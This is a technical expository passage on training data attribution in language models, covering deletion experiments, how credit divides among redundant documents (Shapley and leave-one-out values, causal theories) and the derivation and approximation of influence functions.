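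The researchers trained five 67-million-parameter models on 2.4 million sentences from Wikipedia, varying only the random starting weights. They tested the models on pairs of sentences such as "Raymond is selling this sketch" and "Raymond is selling this sketches", and counted a pair as correct if the model gave the grammatical sentence a higher probability. Guessing would score 50%.

For each phenomenon, they used some of the pairs and an influence function to rank every training sentence by its support for the grammatical versions. Hand-written rules picked out the sentences that showed the construction directly, and the researchers set these aside. They deleted the 60,000 most influential of the remaining sentences, about 2.5% of the data, and retrained from the same starting weights with the other sentences in the same order. They then tested the new model on pairs that had played no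 part in the ranking. For comparison, they deleted 60,000 random sentences of similar length and word frequency. Some of the results, averaged over the five models:

| Grammatical example | All data | Random sentences removed | Influential sentences removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The woman cleans every public park | 92.6% | 93.1% | 89.9% |
| Craig explored that grocery store | 94.1% | 94.2% | 85.6% |
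| Boys that aren't disturbing Natalie suffer | 73.6% | 76.5% | 64.2% |
| Only Bill would ever complain | 81.9% | 83.9% | 42.0% |
| It's herself who Karen criticized | 55.4% | 50.7% | 6.3% |

Removing the influential sentences lowered accuracy more than removing random ones for all 15 grammatical phenomena in all five models. The additional loss ranged from 3.2 to 44.4 percentage points, with a median of about 12. Shared vocabulary does not explain the difference, since removing 60,000 sentences chosen for their similar words generally did much less damage. The deletions mostly affected the targeted phenomenon, lowering accuracy on it by a median of 11.4 points and on any other by 0.3.

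The largest losses go beyond forgetting a rule, which should lower accuracy only to about 50%. In the last row accuracy fell to 6.3%, so the model now strongly preferred the ungrammatical sentence. The deletion had removed sentences that favoured the grammatical form and left those that favoured the ungrammatical one. Dai and colleagues found that the losses were generally largest where the original models had been least accurate, and suggest that such knowledge may rest on a few sentences or on superficial patterns. Agreement between a simple subject and its verb, however, survived the removal of the 60,000 sentences almost intact. This knowledge applies to new sentences and does not depend on any small set of sources, as abstracted knowledge should.

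Direct examples made up at most 34.1% of the 60,000 most influential sentences for any phenomenon, with a median of 5.7%. These shares are low partly because the data contained few direct examples. For questions such as "Should I ever join?", direct examples were about 0.01% of the data, or roughly 240 sentences, so they could fill at most about 0.4% of the 60,000 places, and they did. Direct examples were sometimes much more common near the top of the ranking, making up 90% of the top 100 for sentences such as "There aren't many lights darkening".

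For the five phenomena with enough direct examples, Dai and colleagues also deleted 60,000 direct examples, and accuracy fell less than when they deleted the indirect ones. This comparison favours the indirect examples, because the researchers chose those for their influence but picked the direct ones at random and left some in the data.

Many of the indirect sentences had part of the relevant structure. For example, "Several of ESPN's personalities also portray themselves" helps with sentences in which "themselves" must match a more complicated subject. For 11 phenomena where the comparison was possible, the influential sentences met the rules' structural conditions at a median of 4.7 times the rate of random sentences. Some sentences classed as indirect were actually direct examples that the rules didn't cover. One contained "those products", which shows agreement between "those" and a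 plural noun, but "products" was not on the rule's fixed list of nouns. Nobody checked by hand how common such cases were.

Sindlinger and colleagues cite a contrary result from Oba and colleagues, who put invented words into training sentences. The models learned how to use a new word from direct examples but not from indirect ones. The two findings may be compatible, because evidence for a rule of English appears throughout the training data, whereas evidence for an invented word appears only in the sentences the experimenters wrote.

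Dai and colleagues retrained models after removing sets of sentences, never a single sentence, and the drop in performance from removing a set does not divide evenly among its members. Compared with removing random sentences, removing the top 20,000 lowered performance on agreement in phrases such as "that grocery store" by an extra 5.4 points, and removing the top 60,000 lowered it by an extra 8.6. Dai and colleagues also warn that their scores may miss redundancy and do not predict how large the effect of a removal will be.

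### Facts that no document states

A model can also combine documents into a fact that none of them contains. In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024) wanted to know whether developers can keep dangerous knowledge out of a model by deleting the documents that state it. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5, which is much weaker than current models, on documents that gave distances and directions between well-known cities and places with names like "City 50337". One document gave the distance from City 50337 to Sydney as 16,900 kilometres.

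A single distance from Sydney fits every point on a circle around it, and a second distance, from another city, usually narrows the choice to two points. City 50337 was Paris, but none of the training documents stated this. The model trained on about 5,000 examples for each of five hidden cities. When asked for a city's name, it gave the right one 56% of the time on average. It could also use the city's identity to answer other questions. When choosing among foods from the right country and its neighbours, it gave the right food an average probability of 57%.

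In another task, the researchers trained models on single flips of a biased coin, then tested whether they could tell a 70% chance of heads from an 80% chance. A head is only 1.14 times as likely at 80% as at 70%, and distinguishing the two with 90% confidence takes at least 122 flips. The probabilities the models gave to the two answers identified the right coin for 22 of 24 versions of GPT-3.5 and all 8 versions of GPT-4. No single flip could have taught them this, and removing any one from the training data would have made almost no difference.

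The models seem to have combined the evidence during training, whereas Hintzman's MINERVA 2 combines it at recall. When Treutlein and colleagues put up to 200 of the documents into the prompt instead of training on them, and didn't let the model reason in writing, GPT-3.5 essentially failed on the city and coin tasks.

The ability was unreliable. Models could write out simple functions such as $x + 14$ after training only on pairs of inputs and outputs, but struggled with more complicated ones. They did poorly, though better than chance, when the examples mixed two functions without naming either. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on the four tasks that both attempted, which suggests that stronger models may be better at this. The training sets consisted of thousands of examples of a single task, whereas hints in ordinary training data are scattered among unrelated text. Nadkarni and colleagues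 suggest chains of connections across documents as one possible reason that facts survived their milder removal, but they did not test for them.

In the hidden city example, thousands of documents contributed to the answer "Paris", but none of them supports it on its own. Attribution can therefore trace an answer to the documents that contributed to it without finding a single one that corroborates it.

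## Whether one sentence has a definite share in what a model knows

If thousands of sentences together taught a model that Warsaw is the capital of Poland, it seems natural to ask how much of that knowledge came from any one of them. A writer who wants payment for her sentence would certainly ask. A sceptic can argue that the question has no answer:

1. A sentence's share in what a model knows is whatever would change if developers trained the model without it.
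2. Abstracted knowledge has redundant support: many sentences back the same fact or rule.
3. Removing one of those sentences therefore changes the model less than chance differences between training runs do.
4. Removing all of them destroys the knowledge.
5. Nothing in the facts fixes how to divide this joint effect among the sentences.

Each of the sceptic's premises is at least partly right about facts like the Warsaw one, but together they support a weaker conclusion than the sceptic's claim that a single sentence has no definite share in abstracted knowledge.

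### Ten documents that state one fact

A toy model makes the premises easier to check. Suppose that $k$ training documents state a fact, and that the trained model gives the correct answer with probability

$$P(k) = 1 - 0.5^k$$

The first document raises the probability from 0 to 0.5, and each further document closes half of the remaining gap.

| Documents | Probability of the correct answer | Loss from removing one | Sum of those losses | Loss from removing all |
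|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| 5 | 0.969 | 0.031 | 0.156 | 0.969 |
| 10 | 0.999 | 0.001 | 0.010 | 0.999 |

With ten documents, as with the Warsaw sentences, the leave-one-out effects add up to far less than the group effect.

The meaning of "share" therefore changes during the argument. At first it means the effect of removing one sentence, which is small here (about 0.001) but definite. By the end it means a portion of the joint effect. Disagreement about how to divide the joint effect of 0.999 doesn't make the effect of removing one sentence indefinite.

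Abstracted knowledge doesn't always have redundant support, either. In the hidden-city experiment, a single distance was consistent with every point on a circle. If a model needed two particular documents to work out a city, removing either one would eliminate the whole answer, so the two leave-one-out effects would add up to twice the effect of removing both. Where support is redundant, the effect of one document probably shrinks more slowly than the toy model predicts, since near-duplicates reduced self-influence much less in the experiment by Meeus and colleagues. Experimenters can measure how fast it shrinks by varying how many documents state an invented fact.

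It is also hard to say which sentences belong to the group. In the experiment by Nadkarni and colleagues, many facts survived the milder removal but not the harsher one, so the size of the joint effect depends on which sentences the experimenter includes.

### Effects smaller than the noise

Suppose the probability of the correct answer varies between training runs with a standard deviation of 0.02. To detect the effect of removing one document out of ten, an experimenter trains $n$ models with the document and $n$ without it, and compares the averages. The standard error of the difference is $0.02\sqrt{2/n}$. For a difference of 0.00098 to equal two standard errors, $n$ must be about 3,400, or 6,800 runs in total. Even then, the experiment would detect the difference only about half the time, because the measured difference varies around the true one. Thousands of sentences state the Warsaw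 fact, and with only twenty documents the same standard would already require about 3.5 billion runs in each group.

These figures are sensitive to the assumed noise. A model that is right 99.9% of the time can hardly improve, so a standard deviation of 0.02 implies that a few runs score much lower. With a standard deviation of 0.002, 34 runs per arm would be enough.

In *A Bayesian Approach To Analysing Training Data Attribution In Deep Learning*, Nguyen, Seo and Oh (2023) tested how noisy leave-one-out effects are by retraining small image classifiers without each training image in turn. They trained one set of classifiers on 150 images of handwritten digits and the other on 500 small photographs. For each condition, they trained ten models and took the last five checkpoints of each, which gave 50 samples with an image and 50 without it. They then calculated a p-value for the image's effect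 on each test image, which is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if removing the image had no effect.

| Training data | Average p-value when starting weights vary | Average p-value when only the batches vary |
|---|---|---|
| 150 digits | 0.331 | 0.025 |
| 500 photographs | 0.692 | 0.487 |

The average effect was distinguishable from noise at the usual 0.05 threshold only for the digits and only when every model started from the same weights. More complex models were noisier. On the digits with fixed starting weights, adding a third layer raised the average p-value from 0.025 to 0.370, and using a vision transformer, a larger type of model, raised it to 0.786.

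A high p-value does not show that an image had no effect, and the averages include many pairs of largely unrelated images. Nguyen and colleagues found pairs with a consistent effect in most of their experiments, but these were rare, and they recommend trusting attribution only for such pairs. However, five checkpoints from one run are not independent samples, so the p-values probably understate the noise. Most of the experiments also involved at most a few hundred images, whereas a sentence in a language model's training data is one of far more examples that could affect an output.

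All this supports the sceptic's claim about noise, but a quantity can exist without being large enough to measure. A coin that lands heads 50.1% of the time has that bias even if nobody ever flips it often enough to find out. Likewise, the expected effect of removing a sentence $z$ is

$$\bar{\Delta}(z) = \mathbb{E}\big[f(\theta_{D \setminus \{z\}})\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[f(\theta_D)\big]$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the random choices in training. Once developers have fixed the training procedure, the data and the measure $f$, this is a definite number for every sentence. Matlin and colleagues also define the effect of removal over training randomness. The average is not the only possible summary, since removing an item can change how much runs differ while hardly moving their mean, as Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, point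 out.

The effect of one document also looks very different on the log-odds scale, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, where $p$ is the probability of a correct answer. In the toy model, removing one document out of ten lowers the log-odds from 6.93 to 6.24, a drop of 0.69. This doubles the rate of wrong answers, from one in 1,024 to one in 512. Someone who asks the question once will not notice, but if a company's users ask it a million times, they will get about 1,950 wrong answers instead of about 980.

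If the log-odds varied between runs with a standard deviation of 1, an experimenter could detect the drop with 17 runs per arm. That assumes far steadier runs than before, with most probabilities between 0.9973 and 0.9996. Changing the scale can show whether an effect that looks negligible in probability is large compared with the errors that remain, but it doesn't make noisy runs informative.

On a closely related scale, the problem of dividing the joint effect disappears. Each document in the toy model halves the error rate, so

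$$-\log_2\big(1 - P(k)\big) = k$$

Ten documents produce ten halvings, and each contributes exactly one. This works only because the toy model has such a simple form, and real training is unlikely to behave the same way. Also, someone who pays for correct answers may care about the probability rather than the number of halvings.

### Dividing the joint effect

Game theorists have a well-known way of dividing what a group earns among its members, the Shapley value, named after Lloyd Shapley. Applied to training data, it measures how much a document adds to each possible subset of the other documents and averages the results:

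$$\phi_z = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{S \subseteq D \setminus \{z\}} \binom{N-1}{|S|}^{-1} \big[U(S \cup \{z\}) - U(S)\big]$$

Here $N$ is the number of documents, and $U(S)$ is how well a model trained on the subset $S$ performs. Adding the documents one at a time in every possible order gives the same average. In the toy model, a document adds 0.5 if it comes first, 0.25 if second and 0.001 if tenth. The ten additions sum to 0.999, and each document is equally likely to have any place, so each gets a tenth of the total, or about 0.1.

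*Data Shapley in One Training Run* (Wang, Mittal and colleagues, 2024) explains that the Shapley value is the only rule that meets four conditions. The values add up to the documents' joint effect. Documents that make the same difference to every subset get the same value. A document that never makes a difference gets nothing. A document's values for two queries add up to its value for both together. If everyone accepts these conditions, there is only one way to divide the joint effect, which is a strong reply to the sceptic.

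But people can reject the conditions. In *Semivalue-based data valuation is arbitrary and gameable*, Diehl and Wilson (2025) compare the Shapley value with two rules that average the same differences with other weights. The Banzhaf value weights every subset equally, and the leave-one-out effect puts all the weight on the subset containing every other document. In the toy model, the Banzhaf value gives each document 0.038 and the leave-one-out effect gives it 0.001. Neither set of values adds up to 0.999, the total.

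The Shapley value also divides credit in a way that the training data don't determine. In the toy model, two documents each give a probability of 0.5 on their own and 0.75 together, so their contributions overlap by 0.25. The Shapley value subtracts half of the overlap from each, which leaves each with 0.375. As Behnam (2026) describes in *Top-k Retrieval Leaves Memory Value Undetermined*, the general pattern is that the rule gives each item in a set an equal share of whatever the set creates jointly. An equal split seems fair if nothing distinguishes the two documents. That is a reason to choose the rule, but it doesn't show that the credit was already divided that way.

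### Units, baseline and measure

People who agree to use the Shapley value still have to decide what counts as one item. For example, if one of the ten documents contains two sentences about the fact, an auditor could score those sentences separately while treating each of the other nine documents as one item.

| How the auditor counts the first document | Its total share | Share of each other document |
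|---|---|---|
| As one item | 0.100 | 0.100 |
| As two sentences, either of which does the work of both | 0.164 | 0.093 |
| As two sentences that are useless apart | 0.036 | 0.107 |

Scoring a document's sentences separately changes the document's share, even though the training data and the model stay the same. Scoring by sentence would favor a writer who repeats herself, while scoring by document would favor one who spreads a fact over two sentences.

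Counting by owner changes the shares again. If one publisher owns nine of the documents and another owns one, the small publisher's share is 0.100 when documents are the items but 0.250 when publishers are. The second figure is the average of the 0.5 its document adds when it comes first and the 0.001 it adds when it comes second.

Sometimes the available experiments cannot separate the contributions of two items. Behnam studied AI agents that look up notes from a store, and asked what can be learned about each note's value from a log of the agents' successes. If an agent always retrieves two notes together, the log may determine the sum of their values, but not how it is divided between them. The same would hold for two sentences that occur only in the same documents, if experimenters add and remove only whole documents. They could learn more by deleting one sentence and leaving the other.

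The Shapley value also requires a baseline. The toy model treats the rest of the training data as given and assumes that a model trained without any of the ten documents is never right. But a model can't use the ten documents unless it has learned English from other text. If the auditor counts the rest of the data as an eleventh item, without which the model is never right, that item gets 0.818 and each document's share drops from 0.100 to 0.018. The first division splits credit among the ten documents given the rest of the data, and the second splits it among all the data. Both meet all four conditions, and a court or a publisher can't determine from the training data which one it should use.

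The baseline matters because the Shapley value depends partly on models that nobody would train. Diehl and Wilson give the example of a regression with 100 variables, which has no unique solution when fitted to fewer than 100 records. The analyst therefore has to invent a score for every subset that small. One software package ignores subsets of fewer than five records by default.

They tested how much such choices matter on several ordinary datasets, using models far simpler than a language model. On a credit dataset, changing the treatment of small subsets could shift the median record's payment by about five times the average payment, and some payments by up to 15 times. The leave-one-out effect avoids this problem because it only compares models trained on all the data with models trained on all but one item.

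The choice of measure also affects the division. Suppose a model answers correctly 90% of the time with document A alone, 40% with document B alone, and 94% with both. B's Shapley value is 23% of the total if the measure is the probability of a correct answer, and 18% if it is the number of times the error rate has halved. If the measure is whether the model is right more than half the time, B's share is zero, because A alone is enough and B alone is not.

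Diehl and Wilson point out that rescaling a performance score can change the Shapley values without changing the ranking of models. Rescaling also changes the sizes of leave-one-out effects, but it keeps the documents in the same order. They also show that a biased auditor could, with little computation, search through defensible measures for the one that pays a favoured group best. Anyone using Shapley values to set payments should therefore fix the units, baseline and measure before seeing the results.

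### Fires with more than one cause

Philosophers have met the same difficulty in cases of overdetermination, where two causes would each have been enough. Under the "but-for" test, which courts often use, one event causes another if the second would not have happened without the first. Suppose two arsonists each drop a match in a dry forest, and either match alone would burn it down. The forest would still have burned if one of them had stayed away, so by this test neither caused the fire.

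The test also fails when one cause prevents another from acting, which philosophers call preemption. *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (2026) gives the example of Alice, a loan applicant who was rejected because of her gender before any credit check. The credit check would also have led to her rejection.

David Lewis, who developed the best-known theory of causes as difference-makers, set aside symmetrical cases like the arsonists. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001), he thought people had no clear judgements about these cases, so they could not be used to test a theory. For events that involve chance, Lewis held that an effect depends on a cause if the effect would have been much less likely without it. By that standard, the correct answer in the toy model depends on a document that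 is its only source, since removing the document would lower the answer's chance from 0.5 to 0. The answer doesn't depend on any one of ten source documents, because its chance would fall only from 0.999 to 0.998 without that document.

Halpern and Pearl's *Causes and Explanations* relaxes the but-for test by letting the tester first change some of the circumstances, as long as this does not interfere with the process that actually produced the outcome. Suppose two arsonists each drop a match, and either match is enough to burn down the forest. If the second had not dropped a match, the fire would have depended on the first, so the first is a cause. By the same reasoning, so is the second. Likewise, if any one of ten documents would have been enough for a correct answer, each of the ten is a cause of it.

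Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, later restricted the tester to holding circumstances as they actually were. The second match was in fact burning, so removing the first makes no difference. Under this definition, the cause is the pair of matches, and each match is only "part of a cause". Likewise, the cause would be the whole set of ten documents.

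Halpern says he knows of no convincing way to show that any definition is the right one. His verdict also depends on how much detail the description includes. If it includes the fact that two matches made the fire more intense, each match can count as a cause again. Similarly, an auditor who checks only whether a model outputs "Warsaw" may find that one sentence made no difference, while an auditor who checks the exact probability finds a small difference.

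These definitions identify causes but don't measure how much each one contributed. Chockler and Halpern's *Responsibility and Blame* adds a degree of responsibility, $1/(N+1)$, where $N$ is the smallest number of other changes that would make the cause decisive. If a candidate wins by 11 votes to 0, five other voters would have to switch before one vote could decide the result, so each voter's responsibility is 1/6. The 11 degrees add up to 11/6, which is more than 1, so they cannot be shares of the result. The Shapley value would give each voter 1/11, and those shares add up to 1.

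The degree of responsibility also depends on the choice of units. In an example from *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014), one voter controls 1,000 votes and another controls one. If the first voter can split the votes, an even split would make the second voter decisive, so the second voter's responsibility is 1/2. If the 1,000 votes must go together, the second voter can never be decisive and so has no responsibility. The philosophical literature therefore supports the sceptic's claim that the facts alone do not determine how to divide responsibility, though it gives no reason to doubt that each match was burning and would have been enough.

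### A sentence's place in the training order

Unlike the arsonists' matches, which are interchangeable, training texts arrive in an order. In a standard example of preemption, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's rock shatters it a moment before Billy's would have. Under both Halpern and Pearl's definition and Halpern's later one, Suzy's throw is the cause because her rock actually hit the bottle.

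Similarly, a model can learn little from later Warsaw sentences after training on earlier ones. An auditor could therefore credit each document with the improvement that occurred when the model trained on it. If the toy model trains on its ten documents one at a time and each closes half of the remaining gap, the first gets a credit of 0.5 and the last about 0.001.

Wang and colleagues use a version of this approach. For each step of one training run, they measure how the texts in the batch changed the loss on the query, divide that change among the texts with the Shapley value, and add up each text's shares over all the steps. They wanted to assign credit for one particular model rather than for an average over retrained ones.

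| Rule | First document in training | Last document in training | Sum over all ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out effect | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.010 |
| Banzhaf value | 0.038 | 0.038 | 0.375 |
| Shapley value, retraining on subsets | 0.100 | 0.100 | 0.999 |
| Shapley value, step by step in one run | 0.500 | 0.001 | 0.999 |

The last two rows both use the Shapley value, which is unique once the auditor has decided what $U$ measures. Its uniqueness therefore does not determine whether the first document should get a share of 0.1 or 0.5.

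Removal can also take the order into account. Wang, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Capturing the Temporal Dependence of Training Data Influence*, a later paper with the same lead author, use what they call the trajectory-specific leave-one-out effect. To calculate it exactly, one would go back to the step $s$ at which the model trained on a text, skip only that text, and repeat the rest of the run in the same order:

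$$\Delta_s(z) = f(\theta'_T) - f(\theta_T)$$

Here $\theta_T$ are the final parameters of the real run and $\theta'_T$ those of the altered one. Both runs use the same random choices, so the result is a definite number for one particular model. Two identical sentences can have different effects if they come at different points in training.

Early texts can score low on this measure. In an example from Wang and colleagues, a text about quantum computing has less influence on the final model if many similar texts come later, because those can teach the same concepts. Crediting improvements step by step therefore favours early documents, while removing them from the run can show that later ones would have made up for them. In the toy model, the first document gets 0.5 by step-by-step crediting and 0.001 by removal.

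Wang and colleagues estimated these effects for a model with 410 million parameters, without retraining it. The average influence of a text was high for a very short phase early in training, low for a long stretch afterwards, and then rose gradually towards the end. They also trained GPT-2 for three passes through a collection of Wikipedia articles and looked for the training texts with the most influence on a passage about a military video game. An article about the history of war scored higher than an exact copy of the passage after the first pass, but the copy ranked first after the second and third. They had checked their estimates against actual removal of training data only for a small network trained on handwritten digits, so the results for language models are less certain.

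Wang and colleagues' paper on the Shapley value found that a training text still contributed significantly to GPT-2's predictions of a completely rewritten version on the same topic. They argue that some owners should receive royalties even when a model's output does not resemble their text. The finding is a good reason to look beyond verbatim recall, but it does not determine the size of a royalty, which depends on whether the payer credits the improvement at each step or the loss from removing the text.

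### Which questions have an answer

The sceptic's argument bundles together questions that deserve different verdicts:

| Question | Verdict |
|---|---|
| How much less likely would the locker code be without the only notice that states it? | Well defined, and large enough to measure |
| How much less likely would "Warsaw" be without one of thousands of sentences that state the fact? | Defined, but probably undetectable by retraining |
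| What portion of the joint effect of those sentences belongs to one of them? | Defined only after choosing a rule, units, a baseline and a measure |
| Which one of those sentences did the answer come from? | Undefined, because the question assumes that there was only one |

A division of credit can be useful even if it rests on convention. Business partners can agree on how to split their profits without believing that only one split is correct, and publishers could do the same with payments for training data. But it would be a mistake for an auditor to present the agreed split as a discovery about the model.

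A question can also change category if the auditor asks about a larger group of documents. In the toy model with a standard deviation of 0.02, detecting the removal of one document out of ten takes about 3,400 runs per arm. Detecting the removal of five takes four runs per arm, but this measures the effect of the five documents as a group.

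## How influence functions estimate a sentence's effect

Measuring the effect of one document by retraining can take thousands of runs. An influence function estimates that effect from the finished model alone, by calculating how the model's output would change if one training text counted slightly less. The technique comes from 1970s statistics, and Pang Wei Koh and Percy Liang brought it to deep learning in 2017. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae and colleagues, 2023) extended it to language models with up to 52 billion parameters.

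### From a small change of weight to a formula

Suppose training finds the parameters $\theta^*$ that minimise the average loss over $N$ training items:

$$L(\theta) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ell(z_i, \theta)$$

Now give one item $z$ some extra weight $\epsilon$, so that training minimises $L(\theta) + \epsilon\,\ell(z,\theta)$ instead. Adding a second copy of $z$ means $\epsilon = 1/N$, and removing $z$ means $\epsilon = -1/N$. The best parameters now depend on $\epsilon$. At a minimum the slope is zero in every direction, so

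$$\nabla L(\theta(\epsilon)) + \epsilon\,\nabla \ell(z, \theta(\epsilon)) = 0$$

Differentiating this with respect to $\epsilon$ and setting $\epsilon = 0$ gives the rate at which the best parameters move:

$$H\,\theta'(0) + \nabla \ell(z,\theta^*) = 0 \quad\Rightarrow\quad \theta'(0) = -H^{-1}\nabla \ell(z,\theta^*)$$

$H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of $L$. It describes the curvature of the loss, or how quickly the slope changes as the parameters move. Removing $z$ shifts the parameters only a little in directions where the loss curves steeply, because a larger shift would quickly raise the loss on the other training items. A gradient of the same size shifts them much further in directions where the loss is nearly flat.

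Removing $z$ therefore moves the parameters by about $\frac{1}{N}H^{-1}\nabla\ell(z,\theta^*)$. Multiplying by the gradient of the query measure $f$ gives an estimate of the leave-one-out effect:

$$\Delta(z) \approx \frac{1}{N}\,\nabla f(\theta^*)^\top H^{-1}\, \nabla \ell(z,\theta^*)$$

If $f$ is the loss on the query, a positive value means the text supported the output. Papers use different sign conventions. For example, *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (Zhu and Cangelosi, 2025) calculates the effect of giving a text more weight, so helpful texts get negative scores.

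The factor $\nabla f^\top H^{-1}$ is the same for every training text, so researchers can compute it once per query and then multiply it by each text's gradient. This takes much less computation than retraining the model for each text.

### A model with two parameters

Suppose a tiny model only has to predict whether a passage about a capital city continues with "Warsaw". One parameter, $a$, is the log-odds of "Warsaw" in general, and a second, $b$, is added if the passage mentions Poland. The model trains on 100 passages. Of the 50 that mention Poland, 40 continue with "Warsaw". Of the 50 that don't, 10 do. The best fit matches these frequencies, giving "Warsaw" a probability of 0.8 with Poland and 0.2 without. The Hessian and its inverse are

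$$H = \begin{pmatrix} 0.16 & 0.08 \\ 0.08 & 0.08 \end{pmatrix} \qquad H^{-1} = \begin{pmatrix} 12.5 & -12.5 \\ -12.5 & 25 \end{pmatrix}$$

The query is "Warsaw" after a prompt that mentions Poland. The gradient of its loss is $(-0.2, -0.2)$, where 0.2 is the probability that the model gives to other words. A training passage that mentions Poland and continues with "Warsaw" has the same gradient. Multiplying this gradient by $H^{-1}$ gives $(0, -2.5)$, so removing the passage lowers $b$ by 0.025 and raises the loss on the query by $0.2 \times 0.025 = 0.005$. Actually retraining on the other 99 passages would lower the probability of "Warsaw" to 39/49 and raise the loss by 0.0051.

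Another passage continues with "Warsaw" without mentioning Poland. Its gradient is $(-0.8, 0)$, which is larger because the model gave the word a low probability. Its plain product with the query's gradient is 0.16, compared with 0.08 for the first passage, so this passage would rank first without the curvature correction. But $H^{-1}$ turns its gradient into $(-10, 10)$, so removing the passage would lower $a$ by 0.1 and raise $b$ by 0.1. For a prompt that mentions Poland, the two changes cancel and the estimated effect is zero. Retraining would also show no effect, since 40 of the 50 passages about Poland would still continue with "Warsaw".

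### Assumptions that fail in language models

The derivation assumes that training reached a minimum, that the Hessian is invertible, and that the change is small enough for a linear approximation. The tiny model meets all three conditions.

Language models generally fail the first two conditions. Developers stop training before the loss stops falling, to save money or avoid overfitting. With so many parameters, many different settings can also fit the data equally well, so the loss is flat in some directions and the Hessian has no inverse. Grosse and colleagues point out that when a model isn't at a minimum, the loss may even curve downwards. Whether the third condition holds depends on the text. Removing the only notice that states a locker code would have a large effect on the query, even though the notice's weight of $1/N$ is tiny when $N$ is in the billions.

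The usual repair is to replace $H$ with $G + \lambda I$. The matrix $G$, called the Gauss–Newton Hessian, keeps the curvature of the loss as a function of the model's outputs but treats those outputs as a linear function of the parameters. Its curvature is never negative. The damping term $\lambda I$ adds the same amount of curvature in every direction, which guarantees an inverse. In the tiny model, damping changes the estimates as follows:

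| Damping $\lambda$ | Passage that mentions Poland | Passage that doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0050 | 0 |
| 0.01 | 0.0045 | 0.0018 |
| 0.1 | 0.0028 | 0.0040 |
| Actual retraining | 0.0051 | 0 |

More damping makes the estimates behave more like plain gradient products, and the ranking eventually reverses. Too little damping also makes estimates much worse in real networks. Deng and colleagues note that researchers have no clear ground truth for choosing the amount.

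### What the damped formula estimates

Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, divided the difference between the damped formula and retraining into five parts:

1. Retraining starts from random parameters, while the formula describes changes near the finished model.
2. Damping keeps the parameters close to their current values.
3. An unfinished model would change with further training even if nobody removed any text.
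4. The formula replaces a curved response with a straight line.
5. Researchers can only approximate the inverse.

In Bae and colleagues' experiments on small networks, the first three made up most of the difference. The third, the effect of unfinished training, was the largest for a two-layer language model. They consider that effect a nuisance, because someone asking about a text's influence doesn't want to know what longer training would do.

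They therefore defined a different target, the proximal Bregman response:

$$\theta(\epsilon) = \arg\min_\theta \; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} D_i(\theta, \theta^s) + \epsilon\,\ell(z,\theta) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert\theta - \theta^s\rVert^2$$

$\theta^s$ are the finished model's parameters, and $D_i$ is a Bregman divergence, which measures how far the prediction for item $i$ has moved from the finished model's prediction. With the usual language model loss, using this divergence amounts to training on the finished model's own probabilities instead of the actual next tokens. As *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) explains, the first and last terms are never negative and are both zero at $\theta^s$. The finished model is therefore an exact minimum of the new objective when $\epsilon = 0$, even if it was not a minimum of the original one. The earlier derivation then applies and gives the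 formula with $G + \lambda I$, so *Steering by Influence* (2026) describes the damped formula as the exact influence on a different object.

When $\epsilon$ is negative, the response is the model obtained by making predictions on $z$ worse while keeping the parameters and predictions close to what they were. This may be similar to removing one of thousands of Warsaw sentences. It poorly approximates removing the locker notice, because it starts from a model that has already learned the code and penalises the large change needed to undo that learning. A model retrained from scratch without the notice would never have learned the code. Grosse and colleagues tested their estimates against the proximal Bregman response but did not test how well that response captures what happens in training. They expect it to miss large reorganisations of a network.

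### Influence functions without convexity

The textbook derivation assumes a convex loss, shaped like a bowl with a single minimum. Mlodozeniec and colleagues recover the same formula without this assumption by following a training run step by step, which researchers call unrolled differentiation. Let $r_t$ be the rate at which the parameters after $t$ steps would change if $z$ had less weight. If every step used all the data, the rate would follow

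$$r_{t+1} = (I - \eta H_t)\, r_t + \eta\, \nabla \ell(z, \theta_t)$$

Each training step adds a contribution from the current gradient of $z$ to the response $r$, and shrinks the existing response in directions where the loss curves upwards. If training settles at a minimum, $r$ stops changing when $Hr = \nabla\ell(z)$. Solving for $r$ gives the influence function, $r = H^{-1}\nabla\ell(z)$.

Mlodozeniec and colleagues prove a version of this result for training on random batches, in which the response converges to the influence function plus a component along any flat directions. The proof assumes, among other things, that the step size shrinks at a suitable rate, that the run approaches a local minimum quickly enough, and that $z$ does not pull the parameters along a flat direction at the minimum. If the run instead ends at a saddle point, where the loss curves up in some directions and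 down in others, they expect the response to grow without limit. The result allows the loss to have many minima but requires training to converge, which is an idealisation for a language model that goes through its data once.

Because different training runs can end at different minima, attribution can be treated as predicting a distribution of models. Someone could train several models on all the data, then add $\frac{1}{N}H^{-1}\nabla\ell(z)$ to the parameters of each. The results approximate a sample of models trained without $z$. Comparing the two sets shows how removing $z$ affects the average and spread of the distribution.

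### Approximating the curvature

The Hessian of a model with 8 billion parameters has $6.4 \times 10^{19}$ entries, far too many to store or invert. The simplest shortcut is to replace $H^{-1}$ with a constant, which leaves the dot product of the two gradients. This product correctly estimates how one more small training step on $z$ would change the loss on the query. But when it is used to estimate the effect of removing $z$ from the training data, it can rank an irrelevant passage first, as it did in the tiny model.

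Grosse and colleagues used a closer approximation called EK-FAC, which ignores interactions between the layers of the network. Even a single layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million weights, so its curvature matrix has $10^{12}$ entries. EK-FAC assumes that the layer's inputs vary independently of the gradients at its outputs, which lets it compute the directions of curvature from two matrices with a million entries each. It then measures the amount of curvature along each direction using gradients summed over whole texts, which partly corrects for the assumption. It still misses any curvature that does not line up with those directions. Grosse and colleagues also held fixed the attention layers, which carry information between tokens, so they probably missed some influence that passes through those layers.

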